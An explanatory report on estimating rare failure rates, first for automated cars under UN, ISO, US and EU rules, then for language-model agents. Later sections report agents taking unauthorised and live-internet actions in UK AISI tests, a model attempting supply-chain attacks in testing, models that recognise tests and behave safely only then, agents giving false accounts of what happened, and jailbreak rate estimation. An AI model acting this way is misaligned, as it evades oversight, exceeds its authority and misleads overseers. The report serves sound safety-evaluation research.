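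Lower severity thresholds produce more data, so authorities can check a forecast sooner. But minor events can differ in kind from severe ones, so an accurate forecast of minor collisions does not confirm a forecast of deaths.

In May 2026, SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed requiring manufacturers to analyse the cause of every collision involving the automated system in their road tests or in confirmatory tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause. A manufacturer can legitimately use a crash both to find a fault to repair, as this rule would require, and to estimate the crash rate. But after repairing the software, it cannot simply delete the crash from the estimate and keep all the crash-free miles from the old version.

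### Legal status

Neither text creates a complete set of binding rules by itself. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and Japan, voted to establish Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026, and three countries abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The American vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is then expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation. A party that decides it cannot do so must give the reason in writing.

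UN Regulation No. 185 follows a different procedure and, as of October 2026, is legally still a draft. UN News (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both reported that it was expected to enter into force about a month after the June vote. But the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the day that period ends, in late January 2027.

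Guidance on interpreting both texts is planned for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The first authorities to apply Regulation No. 185 may therefore have to judge safety cases before the forum has agreed how to interpret the human-driver standard.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

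ISO 21448 is the main international standard for the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though every part of a car works as designed. It applies, for example, when a camera works but the software does not recognise an overturned lorry. ISO 26262 covers failures such as a broken camera.

The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A tight cut-in may be a known hazardous scenario. The developer may not know about a hazard such as a mattress on the road until a test car encounters one, and can then add it to the simulator. The developer has to show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

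Rare-event simulation addresses only known scenarios, so evidence about unknown ones has to come from the road. A developer could meet a very strict limit on risk from known scenarios and still have most of its risk come from unknown ones, as in the earlier taxi example.

Under ISO 21448, the developer chooses the acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them, such as a number of hours to drive without a certain event. Following the standard makes the safety argument more systematic, but an assessor still has to judge whether the criteria are suitable, because the standard does not set one acceptable failure rate for all cars.

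### The American position

American law makes it difficult to adopt the UN approach directly. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles. A requirement for a convincing safety case does not fit this system well, because two competent assessors may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Sidley considered it almost certain that the United States would not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text might influence American regulators and manufacturers.

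In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme that would have included independent assessment of a company's safety processes. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026. The agency plans a rulemaking on how to assess the performance of automated driving (RIN 2127-AM99). In July 2026, American regulators formed a partnership with SAE International.

The U.S. government does not currently require companies to submit an estimated failure probability before putting an automated car on public roads, but the car must meet existing federal vehicle standards or have an exemption. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. States may impose their own conditions. According to Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, is meant to replace the state rules with a clearer federal framework.

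This system relies heavily on evidence from after release, so the public bears the risk while that evidence accumulates.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance, but the article gives no values for these thresholds.

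The EU has postponed the requirement until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Road vehicles and aircraft fall under separate safety laws, so Article 9 does not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further rules under those laws.

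Defining thresholds in advance stops a provider from seeing its estimate and then setting the threshold just above it, but the provider can still choose a lenient threshold at the start.

### Numerical limits or structured argument

A numerical limit makes it easier to hold companies to the same standard. The nearest European example for cars is the 2022 EU regulation, which gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indicative criterion and lets manufacturers justify other measures. At 25 miles per hour, that rate equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American human rate used earlier. Outsiders can compare a manufacturer's declared residual risk with that figure and ask about any difference.

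Proving that a new car meets the figure is much harder. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. A developer would have to rely on simulation, and the result would depend on choices that a numerical limit does not control. Suppose two companies have identical controllers that crash only after very tight cut-ins. If one company's simulator generates such cut-ins a quarter as often as the other's, its estimated crash rate is also a quarter as high, and a limit between the two estimates would approve only that company's car.

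Without a shared base distribution of encounters, a strict limit on a simulated rate would reward companies for making their simulated traffic easier. ICAO avoids this problem by specifying the encounters as well as the limit. Such a limit could also draw effort away from hazards that the simulator omits, since work on those would not improve the simulated rate.

A structured argument can address such hazards, but the company writing it wants approval, and its readers may have less expertise than the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess these systems across the full range of real conditions.

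Safety cases have also failed in practice. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was already safe because of its long service record, and including a claim for every hazard would not have corrected that assumption.

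For cars, the better arrangement at present is a quantitative safety case that must include a declared failure probability, an upper bound and the assumptions behind both. Regulators could set common limits first for well-recorded situations, such as motorway cut-ins, and supply the test scenarios themselves. Assessors would have to use some scenarios the manufacturer has not seen, because a learned controller can be trained to pass a published test without becoming equally safe in ordinary traffic.

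## Can the failure rate of a language-model agent be estimated in the same way?

A language-model agent generates text, and a surrounding program carries out some of it as commands to run code, change files or contact an online service, for example. The definition of the failure probability p applies to such an agent too, and researchers have used importance sampling and splitting to estimate how often language models produce particular rare outputs. Estimating the failure rate of an agent in use is much harder, because it requires a realistic base distribution and a reliable way to recognise failures.

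### Scenarios and failures made of text

A scenario for an agent includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the files and web pages the agent reads, and the replies it receives. It also includes the random draws used to choose each token (a word or part of a word), so the same request can lead to a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time.

The base distribution for a language-model agent has to describe the requests, users and tools the agent will encounter. Driving researchers can describe a cut-in with a few numbers and fit a distribution to recordings, but a request can't be described so briefly, and logs of past use provide little information about new users or newly connected tools.

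Failures are also harder to define, because an agent has no equivalent of a collision between two cars. Deleting a folder may be what the user wanted or a serious loss. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions of failure, using 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, so the broadest definition could add about 61,000 failures per million similar queries.

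Testers usually have another language model, the judge, decide whether a run failed. Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one safe run in 10,000. A million runs would then include about one real failure and 100 safe runs flagged as failures, so the estimate would be about 100 times too high. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because it estimates the probability that the judge flags a run.

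A judge can also miss failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system, describes "fail-plausible" errors, in which the system gives people a convincing but false account of what happened. The failures that took longest to discover were in the connections between components, such as the step from stored code to the running system. A test of the language model alone would not include those connections.

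### Rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024) avoided these difficulties in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by choosing a problem they could define exactly. They drew random inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, with each token independent of the others. The model always chose its highest-scoring next token, and a "failure" meant that it chose one particular token.

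The experiments used three small models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could call the model 65,536 times, so crude Monte Carlo would produce less than one occurrence of any of these tokens on average. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in that many inputs, so the rarest reference values have a relative error of roughly 50%.

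Two of their methods used importance sampling. The simpler one calculates how much each input token raises the target's score on average, then makes helpful tokens more common. It treats the tokens separately, so it cannot learn that the target appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. The other method scores whole inputs and draws them from

q(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the model's score for the target token and T controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. A Markov chain produces these inputs by changing one token at a time.

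A third method records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its output, and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. The recordings contain six or seven examples of each but almost certainly none of both together. Recombining them gives about 43 cases in 4.3 billion, or one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may still be dependent, in which case it can be wrong.

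Both importance-sampling methods did better than recombination, and all three beat crude sampling. The simpler importance-sampling method did best on the smaller models and the Markov chain on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to study activations. If a model outputs a hash (a scrambled code) of its input, finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. But the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

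The ranking of the methods depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton used a penalty of p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a tester would not have those answers. They devised a penalty that stays finite for an estimate of zero and reran the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

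They also added a splitting method that works on activations and measures how far the target token's score falls short of the highest score. When the penalty treated high and low estimates about equally, splitting did best on two of the models and tied with recombination on the third. When low estimates were penalized much more heavily, which suits a safety claim better, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. The splitting method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and some of its estimates were far too low because that distribution's tails did not match the real ones.

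### Rare answers to one request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the request and estimates the probability that the model answers it harmfully. The proposal distribution is an altered version of the same model that gives harmful answers more often than the original.

An answer's importance weight is a product over all its tokens, so it can become as unstable as the weights of a long drive. Angell and colleagues therefore look for an altered model that stays close to the original. Outside testers usually cannot use this method because it requires access to the model's internals. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Markov chains over complete answers instead.

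*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to agents whose failures come from unlucky token choices. The work is motivated by scale, since an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each run would fail about once a day if a billion people each ran it daily.

### Extrapolating to more queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate risk for a whole population of requests. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A few requests usually account for much of the risk, so the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger set of requests than the one they tested.

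Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that −ln Q(n) often falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues estimate that factor from the ten riskiest requests in the test set. In a hypothetical case where the factor is two-thirds, the forecast would be:

| Number of requests, n | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability, Q(n) |
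|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 | 6 per million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 340 per million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.6 | 2.9% |

A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each might show no failures, even though a much larger set would contain requests on which the agent fails several times in every hundred attempts.

The researchers used another model to generate requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, then tested their method on those requests. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer. This takes little compute, but it ignores other wordings of the same information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

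Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten.

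For a release decision, the most useful of their measures is aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when each request gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the probability that a request elicits a failure averages one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 requests is about 9.5%, even if no single request is very risky. Forecasts of aggregate risk made from 1,000 requests were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

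Jones and colleagues also asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the developer's instructions. Their estimates of the highest probability of choosing the unwanted action had an average error of only about 15%. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

Like splitting, the method misses failures that give no warning. If one request in a million contains an unusual phrase that always triggers the behaviour, the trend in the ten riskiest of 1,000 test requests will almost certainly not reflect that risk.

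### SCARCE

Splitting needs a measure of danger that rises before the failure, and text has no obvious one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, learn one from examples. They tested it on jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules:

1. Pass each answer through Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, and compress its activations to 64 numbers.
2. Score the answer by its position along the direction in which these numbers vary most.
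3. Use splitting to estimate the probability P(A) that the score exceeds a threshold.
4. Correct for the difference between a high score and a real failure by multiplying P(A) by precision/recall.

For example, suppose two answers in 10,000 score above the threshold, 90% of these are failures (the precision), and they include 75% of all failures (the recall). The estimate is then 2 × 0.9/0.75, or 2.4 failures per 10,000.

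The best version differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values had 95% margins of about ±28%, roughly what counting 50 failures would give. An estimate can be within 2.6% of such a reference value and still be 25% away from the true value, so Wang and colleagues describe the result as agreement within the reference's uncertainty.

An automated attacker succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the round of the attack, so failures in this test were not rare. The researchers multiplied this rate by η, the assumed share of users who are attackers, which ranged from one in ten to one in 1,000. If attackers succeed 10% of the time and η is 0.001, the overall rate is one in 10,000, but a tester could find this by counting successful attacks and multiplying by η. The test therefore doesn't show that SCARCE can find a failure too rare to count.

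The correction in step 4 also makes close agreement easier. If the same labelled answers supply the precision, the recall and the reference rate, the formula reproduces the reference rate whenever splitting estimates P(A) correctly. The 2.6% error is the best result among six families of scores, and the other five had errors from 2.8% to about 4,000%. A tester without reference values could not calculate these errors and would need another way to choose a score. Wang and colleagues propose a statistic for this that picked the best family, but six families are too few to establish that it works generally.

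The calculation becomes more fragile as attackers become rarer, because harmless answers can cross the threshold too. The relative error from this leakage is about

(1/η) × (share of harmless answers above the threshold)/(share of attack answers above it).

At η = 0.001, a ratio of one in 1,000 doubles the estimate. At one attacker per million users, the ratio would have to be below one in 10 million to keep the error below 10%. A second test used a different style of attack and went down to one attacker in 10,000. The estimate was about 45% too high with the usual number of samples, and 7% too high with ten times as many samples per stage and three times as many rounds.

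Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that remains valid if the tester stops early. If each stage does not overestimate its own probability on average, then with confidence 1 − δ,

P̂ ≤ P/δ at every stage.

Here P is the true probability of reaching that stage and P̂ is the estimate. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. The inequality can be rearranged as P ≥ δP̂, which gives a lower limit on the true risk but no upper limit, although the paper's appendix calls the reported probability a valid upper bound. A method that always returned zero would satisfy the inequality, so it does not guard against missing a kind of failure, which is the main danger for a safety claim.

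### Agents in simulated environments

These experiments mostly concern single answers, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps. Agents are in one respect easier to simulate than cars, because a test can use a real file system and real software, which leaves less of a sim-to-real gap in how the environment works. The tester can also save a virtual computer and the agent's text so far, copy both, and continue each copy with new random draws, as splitting requires. But the tester cannot copy an outside website or the people who would have answered the agent's emails, and usually has to simulate them.

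Errors at different steps are not independent, because each step depends on the earlier text. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that several safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same language model. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same action one time in a million. If the shared model misunderstands one dangerous action in 1,000 and all three checks miss it as a result, the combined rate is at least one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times higher.

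Test results also depend heavily on what the agent is told to do and what it can do. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release, it found unauthorised actions more often than with earlier OpenAI models. That result depends on the test setting and does not give a deployment rate. On one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra exceeded its authorised target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be correct because the tests used different distributions of scenarios.

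In an earlier UK AISI evaluation, in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity exercises, according to a technical paper quoted by Willison. OpenAI, whose model was involved in two of the 19 cases, says the agents had been told to act as security experts and break into simulated networks. The institute had also given them internet access and switched off the OpenAI model's protective filters. These conditions are unusual, so estimating a rate for ordinary use from the results would require knowing how often users create similar conditions and how the agents behave with the filters on.

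### Models that recognise tests

A car's controller may behave differently in simulation because the images look wrong. A language model can also infer from the text that it is in a test and act on that inference. Suppose it recognises a share r of tests and always behaves safely in those, but otherwise fails with probability p. The measured failure rate is then

(1 − r)p.

If the model recognises 99% of the tests, the estimate is 100 times too low. If it recognises all of them, the estimate is zero, and running more tests, changing the importance weights or bounding the density ratio will not correct it.

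An agent's belief that it is being tested can also bias the estimated failure rate upwards, because an agent that mistakes a real target for part of an exercise may do things it would not do elsewhere. In the July evaluation, it was unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. It also discusses cases in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. Such reasoning can reveal some cases in which a model recognises a test, but a model may also recognise one without writing this down, so removing the runs that contain such reasoning would not necessarily remove the bias.

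Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution that gives every possible real input a nonzero probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action. This would satisfy the support condition, but the search would still have to find inputs that the model classifies as real use. If it can't, importance sampling returns an estimate of zero, as in the hash example. A method based on activations might work without finding such inputs, but existing methods of this kind have been tested only on single-token outputs from very small models.

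### Users who adapt

Jones and colleagues assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and leave adaptive users to later work. This assumption may be reasonable for accidental failures over a short period, and a developer can check it against recent logs. It is much less reasonable for misuse. Wet roads do not become more common when a car handles them badly, but people who find a weakness in a model can exploit it again and tell others, so the requests that cause failures can become more common.

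Suppose that before release, one request in 10 billion is of a kind that always causes a failure. If someone publishes this kind of request and one request in 100,000 then uses it, the failure probability from this source rises 100,000-fold without any change to the model. An estimate that was accurate for the pre-release distribution of requests would be useless for the new one.

SCARCE makes part of this assumption explicit by stating the share of attackers, η, separately, so a developer can report the failure rate per attack and let others choose η. But attackers may also change their methods. When Wang and colleagues applied the precision and recall measured on one style of attack to another style, the estimate was 42% too low. Remeasuring both on labelled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 3%, but a developer can only do that after somebody has used the new attack.
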